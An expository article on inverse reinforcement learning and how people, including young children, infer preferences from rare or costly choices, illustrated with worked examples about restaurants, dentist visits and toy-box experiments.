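# Inverse reinforcement learning and human inference of preferences from costly and rare choices

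## How a preference is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The observer, who may be a person or a computer program, uses a record of behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. For example, a woman might eat at the restaurant next door every week and at a restaurant across town once a month. An observer who counts visits will infer that she prefers the one next door, by about four to one. An observer who considers the hour on the bus may well infer that she prefers the one across town, because few people would make that trip twelve times a year for a meal they could match next door.

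Both observers are reading the same diary. They disagree because they have different ideas of how her wants lead to evenings out, and each uses that idea to infer her wants from the evenings. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and economics have expressed such ideas as mathematical models, and have arrived at nearly the same formulas.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the woman is, what time it is and whether she has eaten. An action is something she can do in that state, such as walking next door or catching the bus. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action (the bus usually comes, but sometimes doesn't). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. Together with a reward function, these make up a Markov decision process (MDP), where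 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it may assign probabilities to actions.

Reward is how much she wants the outcome, cost is what the action takes from her in effort, time, money or risk, and utility is reward minus cost. Many papers instead combine reward and cost in a single function of state and action, which economists often call "utility". In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) let reward depend on the state alone to avoid overfitting, because an IRL problem usually offers little information about the value of actions. The bus ride can then count against the distant restaurant only as a series of unpleasant states along the way, or through the discount on a later dinner. An observer who leaves the ride out of the state description cannot account for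 its cost.

When an action has later consequences, its value is its immediate utility plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent keeps acting well. This total is usually written Q(s, a), for action a in state s. For a single dinner with no later consequences, Q is just the utility.

A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest Q. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both economic and machine learning methods, that such a planner almost always has one best action in each state and never varies its choice there. If it faced the same state every evening, it would always eat at the same restaurant. The woman doesn't, and neither do most people, so the observer needs a model of choice that allows for variation.

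### From rewards to choices, and back again

The common repair is Boltzmann choice, which also goes by the names softmax and multinomial logit:

P(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and U(s, a) is the utility of doing so. The exponential function, exp, makes every utility positive and stretches the differences between them. The sum in the denominator covers every option b in the choice set, which contains the options the observer thinks the agent was choosing among, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. When the consistency parameter β is 0, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the best option. If two options have utilities that differ by 1, the agent picks the better one with a probability of 73% when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5. When later consequences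 matter, Q replaces U.

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another and taking the logarithm gives a more revealing line, with R for reward and C for cost:

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β · [(R(a) − R(b)) − (C(a) − C(b))]

From choice frequencies alone, an observer can infer only the difference in utility multiplied by β. To infer the difference in reward, the observer also needs the difference in cost from another source and an estimate or assumption about β, because a steady chooser with a mild preference and an erratic chooser with a strong one can produce the same frequencies.

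Bayes' rule does the running backwards:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the demonstrations, the record of the agent's choices. P(R), the prior, is the observer's belief in R before seeing D. P(D | R), the likelihood, is the probability of D if R were true. The observer calculates it by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded choices. P(D) is the probability of D averaged over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. P(R | D), the posterior, is how strongly the observer should believe in R after seeing D.

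Suppose an observer thinks a man is equally likely to value coffee one unit more than tea or tea one unit more than coffee, with β = 1 and both drinks within reach. A coffee lover would choose coffee 73% of the time and a tea lover 27%, so when the man takes coffee, the observer's belief that he prefers it rises from 50% to 73%. Three coffees in a row raise it to 95%. If the coffee is instead up a flight of stairs, at a cost of 1, a coffee lover would be indifferent and climb 50% of the time, while a tea lover would climb only 12% of the time. A single coffee now raises the belief from 50% to 81%. Choosing coffee is stronger evidence when it is upstairs, and the observer can infer this without a special rule about effort, provided they know about the stairs.

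### Three families of algorithm

The earliest IRL algorithms did without noise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and set out to describe every reward function that would make it so. The condition is short when reward depends on the state alone. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the definition of an optimal policy: the action the agent takes must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the chosen action, P₂ for the table under some alternative, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The value of each state under the observed policy is (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and so the condition becomes

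(P₁ − P₂)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative. These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which makes them easy to handle and also far too easy to satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because an agent that wants nothing acts optimally whatever it does. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their answer was a heuristic: among the rewards that pass, choose the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, a search that a standard linear program can carry out.

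Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, list two drawbacks of maximising this gap between the best and second-best action. The observer needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the agent seldom visits some of the states, and in some MDPs there is no gap to maximise because every action has an equally good alternative. The heuristic also involves an implicit assumption about preferences. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. That prior peaks sharply at zero, so using it amounts to assuming that the agent is indifferent to most states and cares about a few.

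In Bayesian methods, this sort of assumption is explicit. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann formula containing Q as the likelihood, add a prior, and keep the whole posterior. They motivate this with a four-state example in which the same policy makes sense whichever of three states the agent is after, so a single answer would discard two good explanations. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a sizeable problem, so their program takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, working out the best policy for each one it tries and spending more time where the posterior is higher. The estimate is the average of the reward functions it visits.

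They tested the method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with two kinds of slightly incompetent simulated agent. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies built on them were substantially closer to the best policy. This is decent evidence that a noisy-choice model can handle mild incompetence, but not that it can handle people, whose departures from the best policy may follow a pattern. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also treated the consistency parameter as unknown and gave it its own prior, so that the observer estimates both what the agent wants and how reliably it acts on it.

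Maximum entropy IRL, the third family, begins with features, which are countable properties of behaviour such as miles of motorway, left turns or tolls. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the Boltzmann form again:

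P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, θ lists the weights, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. The weights must make the average amount of each feature under the model equal the average in the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths could meet this condition. The maximum entropy distribution is the most spread-out of these, so it adds no structure beyond what is needed to match the averages.

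The program guesses some weights, solves the planning problem for them, works out how much of each feature an agent with those weights would collect, and compares this with the record. If the real drivers covered more motorway than the simulated ones, the program raises the weight on motorway. It repeats these steps until the simulated and recorded amounts match. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

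An algorithm can predict a person's choices well without identifying what the person wants. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. It only has to match the expert's feature counts. But if every fast road in the data charged a toll and no slow road did, the counts for speed and tolls would rise and fall together, and the trips would reveal only the combined effect of the two. Drivers who love speed and hate tolls could then make the same trips as drivers who mildly like speed and barely notice tolls. Their choices would differ if the tolls were abolished.

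### The same formula in economics

Economists derived this formula earlier, from different assumptions. Daniel McFadden developed discrete choice models for one-off decisions in 1973, and John Rust (the co-author of the 2026 survey) extended them to sequences of decisions in 1987. In these models the agent makes no mistakes, but each option carries some extra reward that the agent knows about and the observer doesn't. For example, an old friend might be in town this Friday and want to meet at the distant restaurant. If these hidden extras are independent and follow a bell-like curve known as the extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula. The spread of the hidden extras takes the place of inconsistency, and a larger spread means a smaller β.

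Rawat and Rust show that the likeness extends to sequential problems, where the later form of maximum entropy IRL and the standard dynamic model in economics are mathematically almost identical. The approaches differ in how they explain the noise in choices. On the economists' account, the woman's monthly trip was the best thing she could have done that evening. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the less valuable choice is an error. In the maximum entropy literature, the agent has something like a direct taste for variety in its own policy, though Rawat and Rust doubt, as economists, that people have any such taste. Choice frequencies alone can't show which account is right, but the answer matters to the woman. If the distant restaurant closes, she is worse off under the economists' model but slightly better off under a model in which her trips were errors.

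The economists have also thought harder about identifiability, which is whether any amount of data could determine a single reward function. In general, it can't. Rawat and Rust give the example of using the logarithm of how often the agent chooses each action as the reward, which produces a model that fits the behaviour perfectly. The observer who counts restaurant visits is doing the same thing. That observer's reward function will reproduce the woman's diary as long as nothing changes, but it will go wrong when the distant restaurant opens a branch on her street, because it doesn't separate how much she likes the restaurant from the bus ride to get there.

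Extra information can narrow down the possible rewards. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state by assumption (staying at home is worth zero, for instance) and measure the rest against it. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly but can mispredict what happens under new conditions. It also helps to observe the same agent in two environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, such as by continuing to watch the woman after she moves across town. Under suitable conditions, the two sets of observations determine the reward up to an added constant.

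### Mind-reading as inverse reinforcement learning

Psychologists call the human ability to reason about what other people think and want theory of mind. Jara-Ettinger (2019) argues in the review *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* that this ability can be modelled as IRL. A person's beliefs correspond to the model of the world, their desires to the reward function, and their intentions to the policy. An observer predicts what someone will do by running the model forward with the beliefs and desires they suppose that person to have, and explains what someone did by inverting the model to infer beliefs and desires from the action. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, make the same distinction between models of how people decide and models of how people interpret others' decisions.

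Jara-Ettinger gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. She may have been distracted, lost track of time or mistaken the date. Then it occurs to the person waiting that the café has a second branch beside the friend's office, and that she is probably there. People consider several such explanations at once and weigh them much as Bayes' rule requires. Jara-Ettinger cites work in which Bayesian IRL, applied to simple two-dimensional displays, gave judgements like those of human observers about an agent's goals, beliefs, desires and helpfulness. He also draws on the naive utility calculus, the hypothesis that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs, which psychologists have tested on infants, children and adults.

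The thesis is less precise than the paper's title suggests. Jara-Ettinger says that researchers hardly agree on which part of the algorithm corresponds to which part of the mind: some have treated the reward function as a goal, others as a desire, and others as an intention tied to one context.

Reward functions lack the structure of desires. A number for each state doesn't show where the reward comes from, so it is little help in a new setting. Desires depend on one another and on circumstances. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or mostly in the morning, or may like coffee with sugar but care for neither alone. Jara-Ettinger thinks this is fixable, and points to models that build a desire from simpler pieces, much like a sentence, and then compute the reward function it implies in each context. The usual algorithms have a similar problem with beliefs. They represent everything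 the agent believes about the relevant world at once, whereas a person who sees Sally sip from a coffee cup and spit out the drink infers only that she didn't know there was leftover wine in the cup.

Actions also underdetermine costs and rewards. A man who walks to the nearer and worse café may be indifferent to good coffee, or he may have a meeting in ten minutes, or his friends may be inside. His choice doesn't even determine how many costs and rewards are involved. This is the same identifiability problem that economists face, and human observers face it too. Jara-Ettinger concludes that an observer needs strong prior knowledge of what people tend to want, in general and in each kind of situation. If people infer preferences better than an algorithm does, part of the reason may be that they already know that people have commitments such as meetings.

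His last and most fundamental concession is that IRL usually assumes all agents turn beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. Human observers know that two people with the same beliefs and desires can reasonably act differently, and that people forget, get impatient and miss solutions that look obvious afterwards. An observer who attributes all of this to the reward function is using a misspecified model, one that doesn't match how the agent really chooses. A richer language for desires would not fix this, because the observer would have to learn how the particular person thinks.

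### Three meanings of "rare"

The distant restaurant is a rare choice, and "rare" can mean several things that enter the formulas in different places.

An item can be rare among the available options. If a tin holds thirty plain biscuits and two chocolate ones, a random pick would be chocolate one time in sixteen, so chance is a poor explanation for a child taking a chocolate one. This kind of rarity depends on the choice set, which the Boltzmann formula sums over in its denominator, so an observer who never saw what else was in the tin can't use it.

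The record D may also show that this person seldom chooses a thing. Other things equal, a low count means low utility, but the count doesn't show whether the utility is low because the reward is small or because the cost is high.

A choice can also be rare in the sense that few people make it. This kind of rarity mainly affects the prior, P(R). Few diners order tripe, so an observer who knows this starts out doubting that any particular diner likes it. If she then orders it, the observer learns more about how she differs from other people than if she had ordered chips. But a dish may also be rarely ordered because it is expensive or because few restaurants serve it, so the observer can't conclude from its rarity alone that few people like it.

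The restaurant across town appears rarely in the woman's diary. It isn't scarce among her options, since she has only two, and the observer doesn't know whether the people who live beside it eat there every night.

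## A calculated example: the distant restaurant visited rarely

A numerical example shows how much the conclusions of the two observers of the woman's diary differ. Restaurant A is next door and restaurant B is across town. The trip to A lowers her utility by 1 and the trip to B lowers it by 4, in the same units as reward. She picks B on 20% of the evenings when she eats out, and her consistency parameter β is 1. Dinner has no later consequences, so the Boltzmann formula can use utilities directly.

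The logarithm of the odds of B is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386

and with β = 1 this equals the utility of B minus the utility of A. An observer who leaves cost out treats utility as reward, and infers that B is worth 1.386 less to her than A. An observer who includes cost solves

−1.386 = [R(B) − R(A)] − (4 − 1)

and infers that B is worth 1.614 more. They ran the same algorithm on the same data and got opposite answers. A friend who wants to have her favourite dinner delivered on her birthday would order from A on the first answer and from B on the second.

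Allowing for cost doesn't always make the rarely chosen restaurant the favourite. If she went to B on only 1% of evenings, the log-odds would be −4.595, and adding back the extra cost of 3 would still leave B worth 1.595 less. The observers disagree about her favourite whenever B's share is between 4.7%, which the extra cost alone would produce, and 50%. Out of sixty dinners a year, that is between three and twenty-nine visits to B.

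### When nobody knows how much she minds the trip

The second observer had an advantage, which was knowing that the trip costs 3 more. In practice an observer can read the distance off a map, but how much she minds it is a fact about her, like her taste in food. Suppose the cost is c times the distance, with A at distance 1 and B at distance 4. Then

R(B) − R(A) = −1.386 + 3c

which is one equation with two unknowns. The sign turns at c = 0.462. Below that value she prefers A, and above it she prefers B.

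| Weight on distance, c | R(B) − R(A) | B's share at distances 1 and 4 | B's share at equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.386 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.462 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.614 | 20% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 4.614 | 20% | 99.0% |

All four rows fit the diary perfectly. Another ten years of dinners from the same address would make the estimate of −1.386 more precise but would not help determine c.

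Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*: ambiguity is harmless for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. A waiter at B who wants to know how often to expect her can use any row. This would still be true if both restaurants moved two stops further out, because the gap in distance would still be 3. The friend with the birthday dinner can't use just any row, because delivery removes the gap. Rawat and Rust cite economists who sorted predictions about changed conditions in the same way and found that the ambiguity doesn't affect some important classes of prediction, while others depend heavily on which assumption the analyst adds.

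### A second address

Now suppose she moves to a flat equally far from both restaurants and eats at B on 83.4% of evenings. Distance cancels out of the comparison, whatever c is, so the reward difference is ln(0.834 / 0.166) = 1.614. Substituting this into the equation from the first flat gives 1.614 = −1.386 + 3c, so c = 1.

This works only if her tastes stayed the same when she moved. If she had grown fonder of B by one unit after the move, the observer would have calculated c = 1.33 and noticed nothing wrong, because these two equations have a solution for any pair of choice frequencies. Observing her choices from a third address would provide a check.

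The gap in distance must also differ enough between the two addresses. With sixty dinners recorded at each flat, chance would typically throw the estimate of c off by about 0.16, which is accurate enough to show that c is above 0.462. If the move had shortened the gap only from 3 to 2.9, the typical error would be about 4.5, and the observer would learn almost nothing about c. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes the general point that two environments can determine a reward function in principle, yet the equations linking them can be so nearly redundant that small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

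### The same gap in maximum entropy IRL

Maximum entropy IRL seems well suited to this, since distance can be one of its features. Let the features be visits to A, visits to B and distance travelled, with weights θ_A, θ_B and θ_D. A dislike of distance makes θ_D negative, so θ_D = −c. The diary entries from the first flat average 0.8 visits to A, 0.2 visits to B and a distance of 1.6 per evening.

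The algorithm looks for weights that reproduce these three averages. But in this flat, distance is always one times the visits to A plus four times the visits to B, so a model that gets the visits right gets 1.6 for free. The third average adds no information. Any weights will do if they satisfy

(θ_B − θ_A) + 3θ_D = −1.386

which is the equation from before in different letters.

The program still returns an answer. In the weight update that Rawat and Rust describe, each weight moves by a small multiple of the recorded average minus the simulated one. If all weights start at zero, the simulated woman at first goes to B half the time and averages a distance of 2.5, so the mismatches are +0.3 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.9 for distance. The mismatches keep the ratio 1 : −1 : −3 at every later step, and the program converges to θ_A = 0.126, θ_B = −0.126 and θ_D = −0.378. It attributes her rare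 visits to B partly to the food and partly to the bus ride, and so infers that she prefers A by 0.252, when she actually prefers B.

The starting point and the units of measurement produced that figure. Recording the distances as 10 and 40 instead of 1 and 4 shrinks the inferred preference for A to 0.003, while recording them as 0.1 and 0.4 raises it to 1.33. No choice of units makes this procedure yield a preference for B.

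Pooling the dinners from both flats solves the problem. In the second flat she travels equally far for either restaurant, so no single formula converts visits into distance for both flats, and only θ_B − θ_A = 1.614 and θ_D = −1 match the three averages. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a general theorem for rewards built from features. It requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. The first flat alone fails this condition because visits to A plus four times visits to B minus distance is always zero.

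They also note, correctly, that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. But an observer who deleted the distance feature in the first flat would get a unique answer of −1.386.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

The general theorems count costs as part of the reward function. They concern how much of that function an observer could recover from unlimited data, before splitting it into liking and cost.

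Skalse and colleagues prove that in a fixed environment, with β known, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann choices if and only if two kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first is potential shaping. It gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the bus ride takes one step, and being on the bus has a potential of 10 while everything else has 0. Boarding now brings an extra 9, and getting off costs an extra 10. Viewed from the bus stop, a loss of 10 one step later counts as 9, so the changes cancel and she makes the same trips as before. Her trips can't show whether she finds the ride mildly unpleasant throughout or enjoys boarding and hates getting off.

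The second kind of change, S′-redistribution, applies when the reward depends on the next state. Only the average reward over the possible next states affects her choice. If the bus is on time for three trips out of four, an observer could add 1 to her reward for a punctual trip and subtract 3 for a late one without changing her behaviour. But if the company fixes its timetable and the bus is always on time, the altered reward function gives every trip 1 more than the original. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, some reward function that fits all the old behaviour will give any expected reward we choose. This doesn't hold if reward depends only on the present state and the action, so it is worth considering that modelling choice before using a learned reward in a new place.

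A perfect planner's choices reveal even less, because they stay the same under any change in reward that keeps the best action best. If the woman were perfectly consistent and always ate next door, her choices would reveal only that R(B) − R(A) is less than 3c. In the example, her occasional trips across town show how much less. Inferring the size of reward differences from noise in this way depends heavily on the noise having the Boltzmann form, as Skalse and colleagues point out in the related case of people comparing two courses of action.

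Cao and colleagues count what is missing. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. A policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. For the maximum entropy model, they can write down every reward function that fits:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(next state)]

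Here E means the average over next states. For any function v the observer chooses, the formula gives the one reward function that produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the total value of being in state s. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward function of the observer who counts visits. A single dinner has one state and two actions, so the only free number is a constant added to both restaurants' rewards.

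### What other environments add

If the missing numbers are the values of states, we can find them by observing the same preferences where states lead to different places. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough. The move to the second flat provides a different environment if each stretch of the journey is a state with its own unpleasantness, because moving changes which stretches lie between her and dinner but not how she feels about each one.

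"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states it in terms of shaping. The method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, since the false reward then explains both sets of behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give a form of the condition that a computer can check. The observer stacks the transition tables of the two environments into one matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. They warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors, so an observer who has only estimated the transition probabilities can get a misleading result.

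An observer who can choose the environments does better still. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity in how a reward function is written, which it treats as superficial, from ambiguity caused by observing too few environments. To reduce the second kind, it gives an algorithm that picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the precision required, at least when the observer can choose them freely. In a simple maze, the algorithm clearly outperformed methods that used one environment.

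Few observers can make a woman move house, but they can wait for a bus strike, a fare rise or a new branch of the restaurant. Her choices after such a change reveal more about her preferences than extra years of diary entries under the same conditions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier IRL work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment. Those methods mostly aimed to reproduce the observed behaviour.

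### Consistency and scale

The second address gave c = 1 only because β was fixed at 1 from the start. With β unknown, the two flats give

β · [R(B) − R(A)] = 1.614 and β · c = 1

She could have β = 1, a preference for B of 1.614 and a distance weight of 1, or β = 2, a preference of 0.807 and a distance weight of 0.5. She would behave identically in both cases wherever she lived, because β multiplies every difference in utility. Observing her choices from more flats therefore wouldn't show which set of values is correct.

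Dividing one result by the other still shows that B is worth 1.614 units of extra travel to her, whatever β is. For one person, not knowing β is mostly a matter of units, and setting the disutility of a unit of distance to 1 fixes them. It is a bigger problem when comparing people. If a neighbour's choices respond twice as sharply to everything, we can't tell from them whether she cares twice as much or chooses with half as much noise.

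Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still yields a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, whereas even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the reward. The reassuring half of this holds when the observer infers the whole utility function, costs included, so that a wrong β stretches everything equally. It doesn't carry over to an observer who takes the cost from elsewhere. Suppose he knows that the trip to B costs 3 more. In the first flat he then calculates

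R(B) − R(A) = 3 − 1.386 / β

With β = 1, the observer's estimate of how much more she values the distant restaurant is 1.614, as before. If he believes she chooses very erratically, with β = 0.3, the estimate is −1.62, and he would infer that she prefers A, the nearby restaurant. An erratic person ends up across town fairly often without much wanting to be there, so her trips are weaker evidence that she likes the distant restaurant. To infer her preference from a known travel cost, the observer also has to know how consistently she chooses.

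### When the need is rare

People also do some things rarely because they seldom need to. A man goes to the dentist about once a year, although he could go every week, and the cost of a visit only partly explains why.

Suppose the money, time and drilling involved in a visit to the dentist reduce a man's utility by 7. In a week when he has toothache, the relief is worth 10, so going has a utility of 3 compared with staying at home. In any other week a visit brings no relief, so its utility is −7. With β = 1, he goes in 95% of toothache weeks and 0.09% of other weeks. If he has toothache one week in fifty, he visits the dentist in about 2% of all weeks.

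An observer who has only the dates of his visits calculates ln(0.02 / 0.98), or about −3.9. If she ignores cost, she concludes that he dislikes going. If she adds back the correct cost of 7, she concludes that a visit is worth 3.1 to him. That value is far too low for a week with toothache and too high for every other week, and it would lead her to predict that he will ignore an aching tooth 98 times out of 100. Knowing the cost was enough to correct the restaurant calculation, but here she also needs a state that records whether his tooth hurts.

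Once the state includes the toothache, the observer has two log-odds, 3 with toothache and −7 without. Their difference, 10, is the value of relief. She can calculate it without knowing the cost of a visit, provided that cost is the same in both kinds of week. The toothache provides the variation that moving house provided in the woman's case. The man has toothache about once a year but goes to the dentist with healthy teeth only about once in twenty years, so his diary will never contain enough of those visits to estimate the −7 precisely. For that estimate, the observer has to rely on what she knows about other people.

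The standard version of the economists' model doesn't cover this case. Its hidden extras can include a toothache that the man knows about and the observer doesn't, but it assumes that the extras in one period are unrelated to those in the next, and a toothache tends to last until somebody treats it. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that researchers make it for computational convenience.

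Another option is to let the reward function change over time, so that the man wants the dentist in some weeks and not in others. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such rewards make the ambiguity worse, because it can now arise at every time step. They prove that their algorithm finds the explanation with the fewest changes in reward. It works backwards from the end of the record, extends a constant reward over as long a period as it can, and starts a new one only when no single constant reward fits the whole period. In the dentist example, it could mark the weeks in which visiting became worthwhile, but without information about the tooth it could not explain them or predict the next one.

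Even when the state includes the need, choices can't reveal how bad it is to have that need if the agent can't affect it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, then observing any number of experts in any number of environments won't identify the reward function, even up to a constant. For example, a woman with hay fever buys tablets when the pollen count is high. Her purchases show how much the tablets help her on those days, but not how much worse a high-pollen day is for her than a low-pollen one, because she can't choose between the two. An observer could assume any amount of extra misery on every high-pollen day and still predict the same purchases. If she could move to the coast to escape the pollen, her decision would be evidence about that difference too.

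## The scarce toy: what children infer from an uncommon choice

The woman with the diary chose between two restaurants, one of each kind. When options come in unequal numbers, the same choice can mean different things. Someone who takes five red toys from a box of mostly blue ones probably likes red toys, but someone who takes five from a box of only red toys may just like toys. Children make this distinction by the age of three or four, and toddlers seem to make it before they are two. It is less clear why they make it. They could be inferring a preference because five red toys would be unlikely to come up by chance, because the person passed up the blue ones, or because finding the red ones took effort.

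### Five discs from three boxes

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, showed each three- or four-year-old a puppet called Squirrel and one of three boxes of toys. The first box held only red discs, the second held equal numbers of red discs and blue plastic flowers, and the third held 18% discs and 82% flowers. In every case, Squirrel looked in and picked out five red discs. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

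In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) showed children a box from which Squirrel took five toys, all of them discs. Out of two choices, children then picked the disc an average of 0.96 times if the box held only discs, 1.29 times if half its toys were discs and 1.67 times if discs were scarce. Random answers would average 0.67. An observer who only counted Squirrel's choices would treat all three boxes alike.

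Keeping the puppet's behaviour constant also rules out some simpler explanations. The children could have concluded that Squirrel liked discs because it always took discs, or because it spent time with them and seemed pleased. Kushnir and colleagues found that these cues weren't enough, and that children inferred a preference when the toys taken from the box didn't match the mix inside it.

Children also seem to treat the preference they infer as a fact about the chooser, not the toy. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues used the same three proportions and had either one or two people choose. When one person chose, preschoolers took the choices to show only that person's taste.

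### Toddlers and infants

Kushnir and colleagues also tested 20-month-olds, with an adult in place of the puppet. The adult took five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the contents. According to *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about the study, the adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toy was scarce. Both boxes contained other toys, so the toddlers must have noticed more than whether the adult had an alternative.

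The inference is harder when it conflicts with the child's own taste. Ma and Xu (2011) tested this with toddlers in *Young children's use of statistical sampling evidence to infer the subjectivity of preferences*. Lucas and colleagues describe a version with 16-month-olds in which an actor chose a boring toy six times. The children later offered the actor a boring toy in 44% of cases if there had been a larger number of exciting toys to choose from, compared with 9% if only boring toys had been available. That contrast could just mean the children noticed whether there was an alternative. However, Ma and Xu also tested two-year-olds in a condition where the actor's choices looked like random draws, and those children didn't infer a preference either.

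Infants also consider how someone chose a sample. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested 130 infants, averaging 15 months old, on whether a ball squeaks rather than what a person likes. The experimenter took three blue balls from a box, squeezed each to make it squeak, and then gave the infant a yellow ball. When three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of infants squeezed the yellow one, presumably expecting it to squeak too. When only a quarter were blue, 33% did. A person who picks three blue balls from a mostly yellow box may have done so because only the blue ones squeak.

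In another condition, the experimenter turned the mostly yellow box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out. The infants saw the same box and the same three squeaking balls, but nobody had selected them. In this condition, 76% of infants squeezed the yellow ball. Infants' inferences therefore depend on whether a person could have picked the sample, as well as on how improbable it is.

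### A model from the study of refrigerator sales

Lucas and colleagues explain the toy-box results with the mixed multinomial logit, which economists have used to study how people choose cars, telephone services and refrigerators. It combines a prior over tastes with Boltzmann choice, where β is fixed at 1. In this model, the child first assumes that Squirrel's liking for each kind of toy comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so strong likes and dislikes are rare. After watching the five choices, the child updates this prior by Bayes' rule. The child then picks each toy on the table with the probability that Squirrel would pick it, averaged over Squirrel's possible tastes and weighted by their updated probabilities.

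This is Bayesian IRL for a choice with no later consequences. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) point out that the two fields are closely related. They add that recent work has found shortcomings in the Boltzmann assumption, which researchers keep using because it is simple and tractable.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues treat each of the 38 toys in the box as a separate option. When discs make up 18% of the box, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula has seven terms for the red discs and 31 for the blue toys. Taking a disc every time from that box requires a strong liking for discs, so the model infers one.

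The predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. The model's only adjustable parameter is the variance of the prior, which makes little difference as long as it is above 1. So the good fit doesn't come from tuning, but three boxes aren't a demanding test, because any model in which scarcity strengthens the evidence would put them in the right order.

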